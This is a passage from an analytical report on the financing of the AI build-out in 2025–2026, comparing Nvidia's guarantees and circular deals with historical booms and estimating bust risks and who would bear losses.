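| Main source of money | Shareholders | Shareholders | Banks and investors, often through contractors |
| Investment | £70–80 million | About £160 million | About £170 million |
| Railways' annual profit as a share of capital | 4.9% in 1842 | Fell from 5.5% in 1845 to 3.3% in 1850 | Fell from 4.4% in 1865 to 4.0% in 1867 |
| Result for investors | Above-market returns | Heavy losses for shareholders | Large losses at many companies |

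*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) calls the 1830s railway boom wildly speculative but profitable. Shareholders funded both that boom and the disastrous one of the 1840s, so avoiding supplier financing didn't guarantee a good result. The industry's profits fell less after the contractor-funded boom of the 1860s than after the 1840s boom, but the 1860s boom enlarged the network by only about half, while the 1840s boom tripled it. The smaller fall therefore doesn't show that contractor financing was safer. How much the railways built relative to demand seems to have mattered more than who paid.

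### How the AI deals compare

Four conditions help to explain the outcomes. The 1840s railways are not in the table because suppliers did not fund them.

| Case | Customers have income from outside the boom | Unrelated users could use the goods | Collateral keeps its value when customers struggle | Support is small beside the supplier's cash flow | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
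| GM's car loans | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Small losses |
| Boeing | Yes | Other airlines | Partly | Yes | Still lending, but very little |
| GE in the 1890s | No | Few | No | Unknown | Securities almost worthless |
| Bitcoin machines | No | Other miners only | No | Not applicable | Heavy losses |
| Railway contractors, 1860s | Little | Neighboring railways | No | No | Many failures |
| AI, mainly Nvidia | Mostly | Buildings, yes; chips, mostly within AI | Not in an industry-wide slump | No | Unknown |

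GMAC's lending was very large relative to GM's cash flow, but it held up because the borrowers and the collateral were sound. Boeing has weaker collateral but lends little. The amount lent therefore seems to matter most when the other protections are poor, as they were for Lucent.

The AI deals are much closer to the aircraft deals than to the bitcoin deals in terms of customers' income. Hyperscalers buy about half of Nvidia's output and earn large profits from other businesses. Nvidia's finance chief estimates that the main AI labs will provide about 15% of the company's data center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes, and she expects their share to rise to about a quarter next year. It is unclear whether the 15% includes chips that the labs rent through cloud companies.

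The investor Tunguz (2026) saw a warning in Nvidia's July results. Sales to hyperscalers had grown 13% in a quarter and sales to other data center customers 25%, while the average time customers took to pay had risen from 45 days to 60. But in the quarter to October, sales to hyperscalers grew faster, by about 23% compared with about 18% for the others, so Nvidia's growth doesn't yet depend mainly on the customers it supports financially.

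Resale is more promising for buildings than for chips. Nvidia's finance chief says the company's Ohio guarantee covers land, power and the building shell (quoted in Jon Peddie Research, 2026). If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, the owner must first try to rent the site to someone else at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell it. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, up to the guarantee's limit (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). These steps would probably save Nvidia a lot of money if OpenAI failed while other labs were still growing. OpenAI has also agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

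Collateral is the weakest part of the AI deals. Nvidia's shares in AI labs, like the utility securities that GE held, lose value when the customer's prospects worsen. Chips are somewhat better collateral because another lab can use them if their owner fails. AI chips can also serve many products and customers, which makes them better collateral than bitcoin mining machines, whose income depends on a single price. But a general fall in demand for AI would reduce the labs' income and the rental price of chips at the same time. How much lenders could then recover would also depend on how long the chips stay useful.

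The size of Nvidia's support is harder to judge. The Financial Times' *Nvidia's chips may be novel, but its 'circular financing' isn't* puts Nvidia's operating cash flow at around $200 billion a year. At that rate, Nvidia's maximum promises equal about 11 months of cash flow, rather than the 19 months implied by the lower estimate in the comparison with Lucent. They also equal 83% of its equity, which was $229 billion in July according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026).

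These promises are sizeable, but Nvidia could afford the failure of one or two customers. The Financial Times warns that guarantees can "turn a valuation problem into a solvency problem", because a shareholder can lose only what it has invested, while a guarantor has to find new cash. Nvidia would probably face a solvency problem only if many customers failed while its own sales were falling.

Google and Amazon have enough cash flow to absorb the loss of what they have promised Fluidstack and Anthropic. Oracle is more exposed because it depends heavily on OpenAI's orders and has much less cash from other businesses to cover a shortfall.

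## How well do financing patterns predict a bust and its timing?

Economists can identify conditions in which a bust is much more likely than usual, but they can't predict precisely when it will start. Their best-tested warning signs are rapid growth in share prices and in credit. Nobody has tested circular financing this way, so any estimate of how much it raises the risk is partly a guess. AI shares fell sharply in November 2026 and some lenders became more cautious, but Nvidia's sales kept growing, and no investment bust had followed by early December.

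### What the statistical studies found

Four papers by the Harvard economist Robin Greenwood and various colleagues cover most of the relevant topics. *Bubbles for Fama* deals with sharp rises in an industry's share prices. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and colleagues, 2022) deals with countries where credit and asset prices rise quickly together. Greenwood and Hanson examine risky borrowers in *Issuer Quality and Corporate Bond Returns* (2013) and orders for cargo ships in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015).

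| Paper | Sample | Warning sign | Bad outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bubbles for Fama* | US industries, 1926–2014 | Shares at least double in two years and beat the market by 100 percentage points | Fall of 40% or more within two years | 21 of 40 cases (53%), against about 14% normally |
| *Predictable Financial Crises* | 42 countries, 1950–2016 | Credit and asset prices both grow fast over three years | Financial crisis within three years | About 40%, against about 7% in normal times |
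| *Issuer Quality* | US corporate bonds, mainly 1962–2008 | Riskier companies issue more of the new debt | Low returns to bondholders over the next few years | Returns were lower; no hit rate |
| *Waves in Ship Prices* | Dry bulk shipping, 1976–2011 | High earnings, ship prices and orders for new ships | Low returns to shipowners | Returns were lower; no hit rate |

The percentages give the chance of trouble once the sign has appeared. The hit rate is the share of crises that the sign preceded. In *Predictable Financial Crises* it was about two thirds, so roughly a third of the crises came without this warning.

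Crashes were more likely after larger price rises. The chance rose to about 80% when an industry had beaten the market by 150 percentage points instead of 100. But the 40 cases aren't independent, since several of them happened in the same few years.

None of the four papers tests circular financing, and some measure outcomes other than an investment bust, such as a 40% fall in an industry's shares or a banking crisis. The shipping study comes closest to the AI build-out. Shipowners saw high earnings and ordered new ships without sufficiently considering that their competitors were doing the same. The ships arrived two or three years later and pushed earnings down. Cloud companies that order data centers for 2028 could make the same mistake whether or not a supplier helps pay for them.

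The signs for AI today are also mixed. By mid-November 2026 Nvidia's shares cost about the same as two years earlier, so Nvidia alone would be far below the threshold in *Bubbles for Fama*, although other chipmakers might come near it. Borrowing looks more worrying. Lichtenberg reports a Fed estimate that advanced computing accounts for about 31% of this year's investment-grade bond issuance by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

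Investment-grade borrowers are by definition fairly safe, so issuer quality doesn't appear to have deteriorated much. But guarantees make this sign harder to interpret, because a landlord's debt looks safer when a strong company backs a weak tenant's rent. Circular financing could therefore make one of the better-tested warning signs less reliable by hiding how much of the money ultimately depends on risky companies.

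### Why timing is harder than direction

If the chance of a bust within two years is 40% and the risk is constant over time, the chance of a bust in the next quarter is about 6%. Someone who predicts a bust for that quarter will be wrong about 94% of the time, even if the 40% estimate is right.

The evidence suggests that risks build slowly. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, the risk of a crisis accumulated over the three years after credit and prices grew quickly. This gives a central bank time to act, but it doesn't help an investor choose which month to sell. In *Bubbles for Fama*, prices in the industries that crashed rose around another 30% before they peaked, on average about half a year after the warning sign appeared.

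Prices can also rise faster because a crash is likely. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, set out a standard model in which an asset's price is the sum of its fundamental value and a bubble:

*P* = *F* + *B*.

Investors will hold the bubble part only if they expect it to earn a normal return. Let *r* be that return and *p* the chance each year that the bubble disappears. In each year that it survives, the bubble must then grow by

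(1 + *r*)/(1 − *p*) − 1.

With a normal return of 8% and no risk of collapse, the bubble grows by 8% a year. If the chance of collapse is 20% a year, it must grow by 35%. Investors who stay out therefore fall further behind as the bubble becomes riskier, and their clients may leave before a collapse proves them right. Real investors are less rational than the model assumes, but they still have this incentive to stay in.

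Selling early in a boom can be expensive, as it was in the 1990s. On December 5, 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. The S&P 500 stood at about 744. It more than doubled to 1,527 by March 2000, and even at its low in October 2002 it was 777, above its level on the day of the speech. An investor who sold that day and held cash would have come out ahead by then because of the interest, but only after almost six years. The Nasdaq, which had more technology companies, rose from about 1,300 to 5,049 before falling to 1,114.

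Professional investors often can't wait that long. Julian Robertson's hedge fund firm, Tiger Management, largely refused to buy expensive technology shares. Its assets fell from about $22 billion in August 1998 to about $6 billion, partly because clients withdrew money and partly because other investments did badly. On March 30, 2000, less than three weeks after the Nasdaq peaked, Robertson announced that he was closing the funds.

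### Attempts to diagnose the AI boom

Wang and Chen also propose testing for an AI bubble separately in each layer of the industry, such as chips, cloud platforms, data centers, AI labs and applications, using several kinds of test for each. They argue that a single verdict on "AI" is too crude, because a chipmaker with large profits and a start-up with none can both have high share prices.

One test compares a company's price with an estimate of its fundamental value. "Residual exuberance" is the natural logarithm of the price minus that of the estimate, so a price 50% above the estimate scores about 0.41. The score's accuracy depends on the estimate's. For an AI lab, a small change in the assumed profit margin ten years from now can make a share that looked overpriced look underpriced.

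Another test looks for explosive growth in prices. In simplified form, the analyst estimates

Δ*y* = α + β*y* + error,

where *y* is the latest price (or its logarithm) and Δ*y* is the next change. A positive β means that prices tend to rise faster the higher they already are. The analyst repeats this over many different periods to date when the explosive growth began and ended. The method can date a boom while it is happening, but explosive prices can simply reflect explosive business. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, for example, so a similar rise in its share price wouldn't have required a bubble.

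Only one of the methods tries to estimate when a boom will end. The log-periodic power law fits prices to the curve

log *p*(*t*) = *A* + *B*(*t*<sub>c</sub> − *t*)<sup>*m*</sup> + *C*(*t*<sub>c</sub> − *t*)<sup>*m*</sup> cos[ω log(*t*<sub>c</sub> − *t*) − φ].

Here *t*<sub>c</sub> is a critical date at which the growth can't continue. As it approaches, the price climbs faster and faster, and its oscillations get closer together. The method's developers treat *t*<sub>c</sub> as the most likely time for a crash, but accept that one may not come. The curve has seven adjustable numbers, so quite different dates can fit the same prices almost equally well. Wang and Chen warn of unstable results and false positives.

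For infrastructure, they suggest checking whether yearly AI revenue covers running costs, a normal return on the capital, and the original investment divided by its useful life. Suppose a data center costs $100 billion to build and equip and $10 billion a year to run, and investors want an 8% annual return. It needs $38 billion of revenue a year if everything lasts five years, or $51 billion if everything lasts only three. This is probably the most useful of the tests for predicting an investment bust, because it concerns whether the spending pays off rather than how share prices have moved.

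The paper concludes, as of May 2026, that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". Its main concerns are highly valued private labs, applications with thin profits and speculative data centers. This seems a sensible reading of the evidence, but it rests on a review of other people's findings, and the paper describes planned statistical tests without reporting any results. The conclusion is also hard to disprove, because it will look correct if some AI companies fail and others prosper, which would probably happen with or without a general bust.

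Wang and Chen mention that circular financing could make a boom more fragile, and they recommend looking at how much of a lab's revenue comes from related companies. They don't estimate how much either should change the odds of a bust.

### What the Fed's survey counts

In September and October 2026, the Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, broker-dealers, investment funds and advisory firms about risks to the financial system. Lichtenberg reports that 87% (20 of the 23) named AI, up from 50% in the May survey. The next most common answer was a broad fall in the prices of risky assets, which 52% named.

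The 87% is the share of respondents who named AI as an important risk, not the probability of a crisis. All 23 could have named AI even if each put the chance of a crisis at 5%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because respondents could name several risks. Two people who both answered "AI" might also have had different events in mind, such as a fall in share prices and a wave of defaults on data center loans.

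The increase since May is more informative than the level because it shows that concern had spread among professional lenders and traders. But they may all have been reacting to the same price swings and news reports. If they had already acted on their concern, share and bond prices would have reflected some of it by the time the Fed published the survey in November.

A better survey would ask for the probability of a specific outcome by a specific date. The Fed could then compare the answers with what happened, as weather forecasters do, and find out whether its contacts are too pessimistic or too optimistic.

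### How much should a forecaster update?

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a forecaster starts with a 25% chance of an AI investment bust within two years, which is odds of 1 to 3. If heavy supplier financing is twice as common before busts as it is when no bust follows, the forecaster should double the odds to 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance.

The "twice as common" figure is a likelihood ratio, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The table shows how much the answer depends on this ratio and on the starting probability.

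| How much more common the signal is before busts | Starting at 10% | Starting at 25% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as common | 5% | 14% | 25% |
| Equally common | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 14% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 times | 18% | 40% | 57% |
| 3 times | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 times | 36% | 63% | 77% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for circular financing, but better-studied signals give some idea of what is plausible. The credit gap that Aldasoro and colleagues tested has a ratio of about 4 (80% divided by about 20%). The price rises in *Bubbles for Fama* have a ratio of nearly 7, because they moved the odds of a crash from about 1 in 6 to slightly better than even. Economists selected those signals partly because they worked well in past data, so a lower ratio is probably appropriate for an untested one.

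A ratio between 1 and 3 seems reasonable for circular financing. It should probably be above 1, because supplier money lets a boom continue after other investors would have stopped funding it. But the practice is common in healthy industries such as carmaking, and the history of railways suggests that overbuilding matters more than who pays. With a starting estimate of 25%, this range puts the chance of a bust between 25% and 50%.

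The ratio also depends on the deadline. Suppliers may cut back on financing before a bust, so generous financing might make a bust in the next six months slightly less likely but one within five years more likely.

Double counting can also make a bust look too likely. Imagine that rapid borrowing and supplier guarantees each have a ratio of 2. Treated as separate evidence, they raise the chance of a bust from 25% to 40% and then to 57%. But if the guarantees made the borrowing possible, the two signals nearly always appear together, and the chance should stay close to 40%. Many lists of AI warning signs have this problem, because high valuations, heavy borrowing, circular deals and concentrated customers are partly different descriptions of the same boom.

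### November 2026 as a live test

AI shares began falling before anything happened to Nvidia's leadership. During trading on November 5, the S&P 500 was down 3.9% and the Nasdaq 5.2%, which left the Nasdaq more than 10% below its October record. Associated Press' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to investors' fear that high borrowing costs would slow data center construction, and to Democratic victories in the midterm elections two days earlier, which had raised the possibility that governments would pause construction.

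Companies that depend on outside money fell further than the market. AMD fell 15.5% that day and CoreWeave 12.5%, compared with 8.7% for Nvidia. This fits the idea that investors see financing as the weak point. However, AMD and CoreWeave shares usually move more than Nvidia's in both directions, so one day's prices are weak evidence.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, amid a scandal over his personal relationships. The shares fell 13% when trading opened and then recovered some of the loss, according to CNA's *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia* (2026). By the close on November 17, they were down 17% since the start of the previous week, and the S&P 500 had fallen four days in a row to 7,340.53, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

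That evening Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Its forecast for the quarter to January was $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, which was above analysts' estimates (The Straits Times, *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future*, 2026). The midpoint would be another 12% increase in three months. This is good evidence that customers hadn't yet cut their orders, although Lucent's badly wrong forecast in late 2000 is a reason for caution.

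Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang on November 23, hours after President Trump called for his return (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). On December 4, the company missed the deadline for its quarterly report to the SEC for the first time since 2006. In its notice to the SEC, Nvidia cited a material weakness in internal controls because senior managers had set a poor example and hadn't disclosed relationships as company policy required (Inquisitr, *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%*, 2026).

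The stated weakness concerns managers' conduct and is not evidence that Nvidia has misreported its sales or guarantees. But the delay postpones the fullest public account of how Nvidia supports its customers, at a time when investors especially want to see it.

The same day's news about OpenAI matters more for forecasting a bust. OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal fourth-quarter target, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). To reach the target, it would need to add around $12 billion of annualized revenue in December.

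The $50 billion figure also conflicts with the earlier report that OpenAI was close to $70 billion in late September. The two figures may measure different things, or one may be wrong. If the lower figure is right, five years of revenue at the current rate would cover 42% of OpenAI's planned $600 billion of computing, not 58%. Growth or new investors would then have to cover about $350 billion instead of $250 billion.

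Investors treated this as news about the whole chain. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years. SoftBank's shares were up 15% in Tokyo before the report but finished the day down 7%, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). If OpenAI fell short, SoftBank could lose money both as an investor in OpenAI and as the backer of one of its landlords.

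The broader market was much calmer. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297.07 on December 4, 0.6% below its November 17 level. More of its shares rose than fell that day, at least until the last hour of trading.

### Did any loans or orders change?

Some lenders became more careful. QTS, a data center operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone, cut its planned borrowing from about $800 million to about $300 million. Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), an AI-written summary of Bloomberg's reporting, explains that some investors wanted a higher interest rate, while others had already lent QTS as much as they could. Blackstone chose to borrow less instead of paying more. The $500 million reduction is less than 0.1% of the debt that companies had issued for advanced computing by October, so the episode is useful mainly as a sign of lenders' mood.

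Another small sign came in early November, when an unnamed seller offered about $500 million of data center loans, according to Ehsan (2026), *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*. One of the loans was connected to a site in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, where Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, a claim that events beyond its control prevent it from meeting a contract. Selling an existing loan doesn't take money from the project, but a low price would make the next loan more expensive.

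*Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (The Culled Criterion, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that banks and loan investors were tightening their terms even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment. It also mentions neocloud bond sales that borrowers had shelved. If this continues and lenders stop fully relying on guarantees, suppliers in circular financing deals will have to put in more cash themselves or sell less.

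All these changes came before Huang resigned or within a day of it, so his departure probably didn't cause them. Higher interest rates are a more likely explanation. The US government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years in early December, and traders expected the Fed to raise its main rate again within days.

In telecom, credit tightened before suppliers' orders fell, and the largest bankruptcies came after that. Credit may have started to tighten for AI companies in November, but lenders often become cautious for a few weeks and then relax. Another quarter of shrinking debt sales would be much stronger evidence, especially if Nvidia's customers also began to delay deliveries.

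### What happened after the warnings of autumn 2025

Warnings about AI share prices were common in the weeks after Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent. On October 8, 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and the head of the International Monetary Fund compared valuations with those of the internet boom. In a Bank of America survey that month, 54% of fund managers said AI shares were in a bubble. In November, a filing showed that the investor Michael Burry, who bet against US mortgages before 2008, held options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell.

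The table compares October 8, 2025 with the most recent figures. The revenue figures are for the quarters to October in each year.

| | Autumn 2025 | Late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 6,754 | 7,297 (December 4) | +8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 23,043 | 24,187 (December 4) | +5% |
| Nvidia's share price | About $189 | About $155 (November 17) | −18% |
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion | +103% |

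Someone who sold a broad index fund on the day of the Bank of England's warning would have missed a gain of about 8%, plus dividends. Cash would have earned 4% or 5% over the same 14 months, so selling cost very little. Someone who sold Nvidia did well, even if they sold because they wrongly expected its sales to fall. Nvidia earned about twice as much per share as a year earlier, but investors paid much less for each dollar of those earnings.

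People who said that AI shares were too expensive have been partly right, at least about the most important one, but those who expected the circular deals to fail have so far been wrong, because suppliers increased their support and spending continued to grow. Most of the warnings are also hard to score fairly, because they included no date or threshold and a claim that a risk has increased can be true even if the event never happens.

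The 14 months without a bust since October 2025 are only weak evidence about who was right. A forecaster who gave a 25% chance of an investment bust within two years, with the risk spread evenly, would have expected to get through those 14 months without one about 85% of the time. For a second forecaster who gave 40%, the figure would be about 74%. The outcome therefore favors the first forecaster by a ratio of only 1.14. If neither has changed their view of the monthly risk, they should now put the chance of a bust in the remaining ten months at about 11% and 19%, respectively.

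## If AI revenue disappointed, who would lose money and what would stop being built?

Shareholders in the AI labs would lose money first, followed by the companies that guarantee the labs' bills and the lenders with the weakest claims. The largest banks would probably lose fairly little directly. Developers would finish most data centers that were close to opening but delay or drop later ones. The world's stock of AI computing power would almost certainly keep growing, but two years into a severe slump it could be less than half as large as if the boom had continued.

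### From a missed target to a cancelled order

Suppose a lab has contracted to pay $30 billion for computing power next year and will spend another $10 billion on salaries and other costs. It expects $40 billion of revenue, enough to cover both. If revenue comes to only $28 billion, the lab is $12 billion short.

A lab that misses its revenue target first asks investors to cover the shortfall. They might agree, but the missed target lowers the lab's valuation, so the lab has to give up a larger share of the company to raise the same sum. Existing shareholders, including suppliers, record losses at this point even if the lab pays every bill.

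If investors refuse, the lab stops signing new contracts, uses any exit clauses it has and asks its suppliers for more time or a lower price. A landlord has good reason to agree, because a tenant paying 80% of the rent is usually better than an empty building. The lab defaults on a lease only if these talks fail, and the guarantor then pays the part of the rent it promised to cover. The developer's lenders still get their money, but they no longer trust the lab, so they charge more for the next project or refuse to fund it. Without that loan, the developer cancels the project and nobody orders chips for it.

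As in telecom, orders would probably start to fall well before any customer defaulted, so anyone who waited for Nvidia's first guarantee payment would learn of the trouble late.

Some guarantees might also begin too late to help. If OpenAI ran out of money in 2027, before the first Ohio leases begin, its landlord could be left with half-built data centers, and Nvidia's guarantees might offer it little protection.

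If OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, as reported, one large lab is already short of its target. Fast-growing companies often miss targets, and OpenAI can probably still raise money, though on somewhat worse terms. The later steps become much more likely if several labs fall short together. Rungcharoenkitkul's model gives a reason to expect this, because its companies overcommit while competing for a few dominant positions, and disappointing revenue then hits all of them. "The larger the boom, the deeper the eventual bust," the study concludes, as quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*.

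### Why a guarantee is worth least in a slump

If a tenant defaults on a data center lease with 20 years left, the owner's loss depends on how quickly it finds a new tenant and how much that tenant will pay.

| | Only this tenant is in trouble | The whole industry is in trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Time empty | Three months | One year |
| New rent | $95 a year | $60 a year |
| Lost while empty | $25 | $100 |
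| Lost afterward | $99 | $760 |
| Total shortfall | $124 | $860 |
| Share of the original rent | 6% | 43% |

A guarantor that had promised to cover the shortfall would pay about seven times as much in the second case. If the guarantee were capped at $400, the owner and its lenders would bear the remaining $460 of the loss.

A guarantor that is also a supplier has less money in a slump. At its October rate, Nvidia sells about $460 billion of products a year and keeps roughly 75 cents of each dollar after production costs. A 10% fall in sales would cost it about $35 billion a year. If the shares it held in July halved in value, it would lose another $47 billion on paper. By comparison, even if it had to pay the full $105 billion on the Ohio leases over 20 years, it would pay an average of about $5 billion a year.

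Nvidia could probably honor its existing guarantees through a fairly deep slump, because lost sales would hurt it much more than the guarantees would. But it would have little reason to issue new ones, which the next round of projects would need. Weaker guarantors might struggle to pay even on their existing guarantees.

Guaranteeing the resale value of chips is more dangerous for a chipmaker than guaranteeing rent. In a November 16 speech, reported by EconoTimes, Fed governor Michael Barr warned that companies giving such guarantees could absorb the losses when borrowers default and lenders sell the assets. Those sales would also hurt the chipmaker's own business, because cheap used chips compete with new ones. Cisco had this problem after 2000, when equipment from failed internet companies flooded the market.

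### How long do AI chips keep their value?

Companies depreciate chips, meaning they spread the cost over the years they expect to use them. In 2025 Microsoft, Alphabet, Oracle and CoreWeave used periods of up to six years for their servers, and Meta used five and a half. Amazon shortened its period for some servers from six years to five in January 2025 because AI technology was changing faster.

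Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips. If it spreads the cost evenly over six years, it records $10 billion a year, compared with $20 billion a year for three years on a three-year schedule. The longer schedule therefore makes annual profit $10 billion higher in the first three years and $10 billion lower in the next three. The company's cash is the same either way, since it paid for the chips at the start.

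Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two or three years was a more realistic useful life for the chips. He estimated that the big cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers' schedules of four to six years matched how long they used the chips, and that its A100, launched in 2020, was still heavily used. Burry answered that a chip can be in use and still earn very little, like the old planes that airlines keep for busy holidays.

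The price of renting an H100, the main chip in Nvidia's older Hopper generation, on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Jensen Huang had lent Burry's side some support in March 2025 by joking that once the newer Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". But Blackwell chips were widely available by March 2026, so customers evidently still wanted the older ones.

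This is good evidence against a useful life of only two or three years, since Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022. It is much weaker evidence about the chips' value as collateral, because computing power was scarce when rents rose. A chip rented for 90% of the year at $2.35 an hour brings in about $18,500. If electricity and hosting cost $4,000, the owner keeps $14,500. If the rent halves, the owner keeps about $5,300, or 64% less. The owner would still run the chip at any rent above about 50 cents an hour. Nvidia could therefore be right that old chips stay in use even if Burry was right that they had lost most of their value.

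Lenders care mainly about what the chips are worth. Suppose a lender provides 75% of the price of some chips, and the borrower repays the loan evenly over five years. After two years, the borrower owes 45% of the original price. If the chips are then worth 60% of that price, the lender is safe. If a slump cuts their value by 64%, to about 22% of the original price, the lender recovers about half of what it is owed.

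### Who holds the debt

*Building AI on credit* (Eren 2026, BIS Bulletin 140) reports that debt and off-balance-sheet arrangements are paying for a rising share of AI construction. It describes how separate companies, set up to own data centers, turn a hyperscaler's lease into debt with a credit rating. This concentrates the risk on a few hyperscalers, according to Universal Asset Owners' *BIS paper says off-balance-sheet AI debt concentrates risk on a few hyperscalers*.

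Meta owns 20% of the $27 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana, the private credit firm Blue Owl owns 80%, and the site is financed by bonds that last about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). Meta's first lease lasts only four years, though Meta can extend it. A capped residual value guarantee from Meta covers much of the gap between the lease and the bonds, so bondholders are relying heavily on Meta.

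The main groups with money at risk are these:

| Who | What they have at risk | When they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and cloud companies, as shareholders | More than $100 billion invested in labs and cloud start-ups | As soon as valuations fall |
| Hyperscalers, as borrowers, tenants and guarantors | Slightly more than $4 trillion of debt and commitments | When they must pay for capacity that earns too little |
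| High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds | The riskier debt and equity; no reliable total | When a project fails and its guarantee falls short |
| Holders of publicly traded AI debt | More than $1.1 trillion, much of it from strong companies | When bond prices fall, or a large borrower defaults |
| The largest US banks | Close to $1 trillion | Mainly if developers or private credit funds fail |

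These sums overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. For example, a bank may lend to a private credit fund that lends to a data center that rents to a hyperscaler. The $4 trillion is a Bank of England estimate of obligations, not expected losses, and includes debt, leases, purchase contracts, guarantees and backup credit (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026).

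The Fed's $1 trillion estimate of banks' AI exposure includes large technology companies and electric utilities as well as data center developers and private credit funds, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Most large technology companies are unlikely to default. If the banks lost 5% of the total, they would lose $50 billion, less than JPMorgan Chase alone earned in 2024.

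But the banks' exposure could grow in a slump. They give data center companies credit lines, and BIS warned in a March note that pressure to refinance or a retreat by private lenders could spread trouble to the banks (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). A data center company that couldn't replace an expiring loan would draw on its credit line, so its bank would be lending more just as the project looked worse. Lucent's customers drew on credit in much the same way in 2001.

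Private credit funds may be the weakest group. BIS estimates that AI companies account for 8% of private credit, so even heavy losses on these loans wouldn't ruin a typical fund. But some funds are already under strain. Fan cites a Fed finding that share prices of business development companies, which lend to private firms, have fallen recently and that these companies still limit how much money investors can withdraw. Those limits prevent forced sales, but a fund that is losing money can't easily finance new data centers.

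Private credit funds also have more than $500 billion of loans to software companies, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. These loans might do somewhat better if AI disappointed, because many software companies compete with AI products. The offset would be small if the whole economy weakened.

### Would it be another 2008?

The BIS's annual report warns of a "protracted investment bust" and of disruption to credit markets similar to the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). The headline mentions only an AI bust, but the BIS was describing a general rise in the price of risk, which higher interest rates could also cause.

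Barr is less worried about direct losses, because debt still pays for a limited part of the boom and the largest banks have plenty of capital. He says the cloud companies' cumulative investment and borrowing hadn't yet passed the telecom companies' totals from the cycle that began in 1995. He worries more about hedge funds, which have borrowed heavily and might have to sell assets quickly after a sharp fall. The ECB similarly says euro area banks have little direct exposure to AI assets but strong links to funds and insurers that have more. When it simulated a severe shock to private credit, direct losses were limited but wider effects were larger, especially for insurers and pension funds, according to the Financial Times article *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

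A partial test came in November, when companies in the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but the effect on other markets was small. This supports Barr's view, although prices partly recovered within days and no important borrower had defaulted. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) still concludes that AI financing, which it calls "complex, circular and opaque", is making stress more likely to spread.

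An AI bust alone would probably do less damage to banks than the 2008 crisis did, when they held large amounts of bad mortgage debt with little capital to absorb the losses. It could still cause a recession. Barr notes that disappointing returns would reduce investment as well as consumer and business spending, and customers would spend less on AI in a weaker economy.

### Cloud companies could absorb the loss by building less

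The best reason for optimism is that hyperscalers could use profits from their other businesses to keep paying rent on a data center that their AI customers no longer needed. Barr says that stakes in AI companies are also a fairly small part of suppliers' balance sheets, although the AI companies depend on the money.

The hyperscalers have less spare cash than this suggests. BIS found that their investment was already growing beyond their earnings and free cash flow (the cash left after investment), so some were borrowing to cover the difference (Fortune (2026)). In March, BIS also observed that the cost of insuring their debt had risen, especially for those with lower credit ratings.

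A cloud company that loses AI revenue can make up the shortfall by building less. Suppose it takes in $150 billion a year from its operations, spends $180 billion on construction and chips, and borrows the other $30 billion. If a lab then stops paying it $20 billion a year, the company could raise its borrowing to $50 billion, or it could cut investment by 28%, to $130 billion, and borrow nothing. Its lenders would be fairly safe either way, but if it cut investment, its suppliers would lose $50 billion of orders.

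The company would also get back the computing power that the lab had rented. If other customers wanted more capacity, the company could rent them this computing power instead of building a new site. A default can therefore reduce construction even when another customer immediately takes over the data center that the lab abandoned.

Strong cash flow makes a financial crisis less likely, but it does much less to prevent an investment bust, as AT&T and Verizon showed in 2001.

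### Which data centers would still open?

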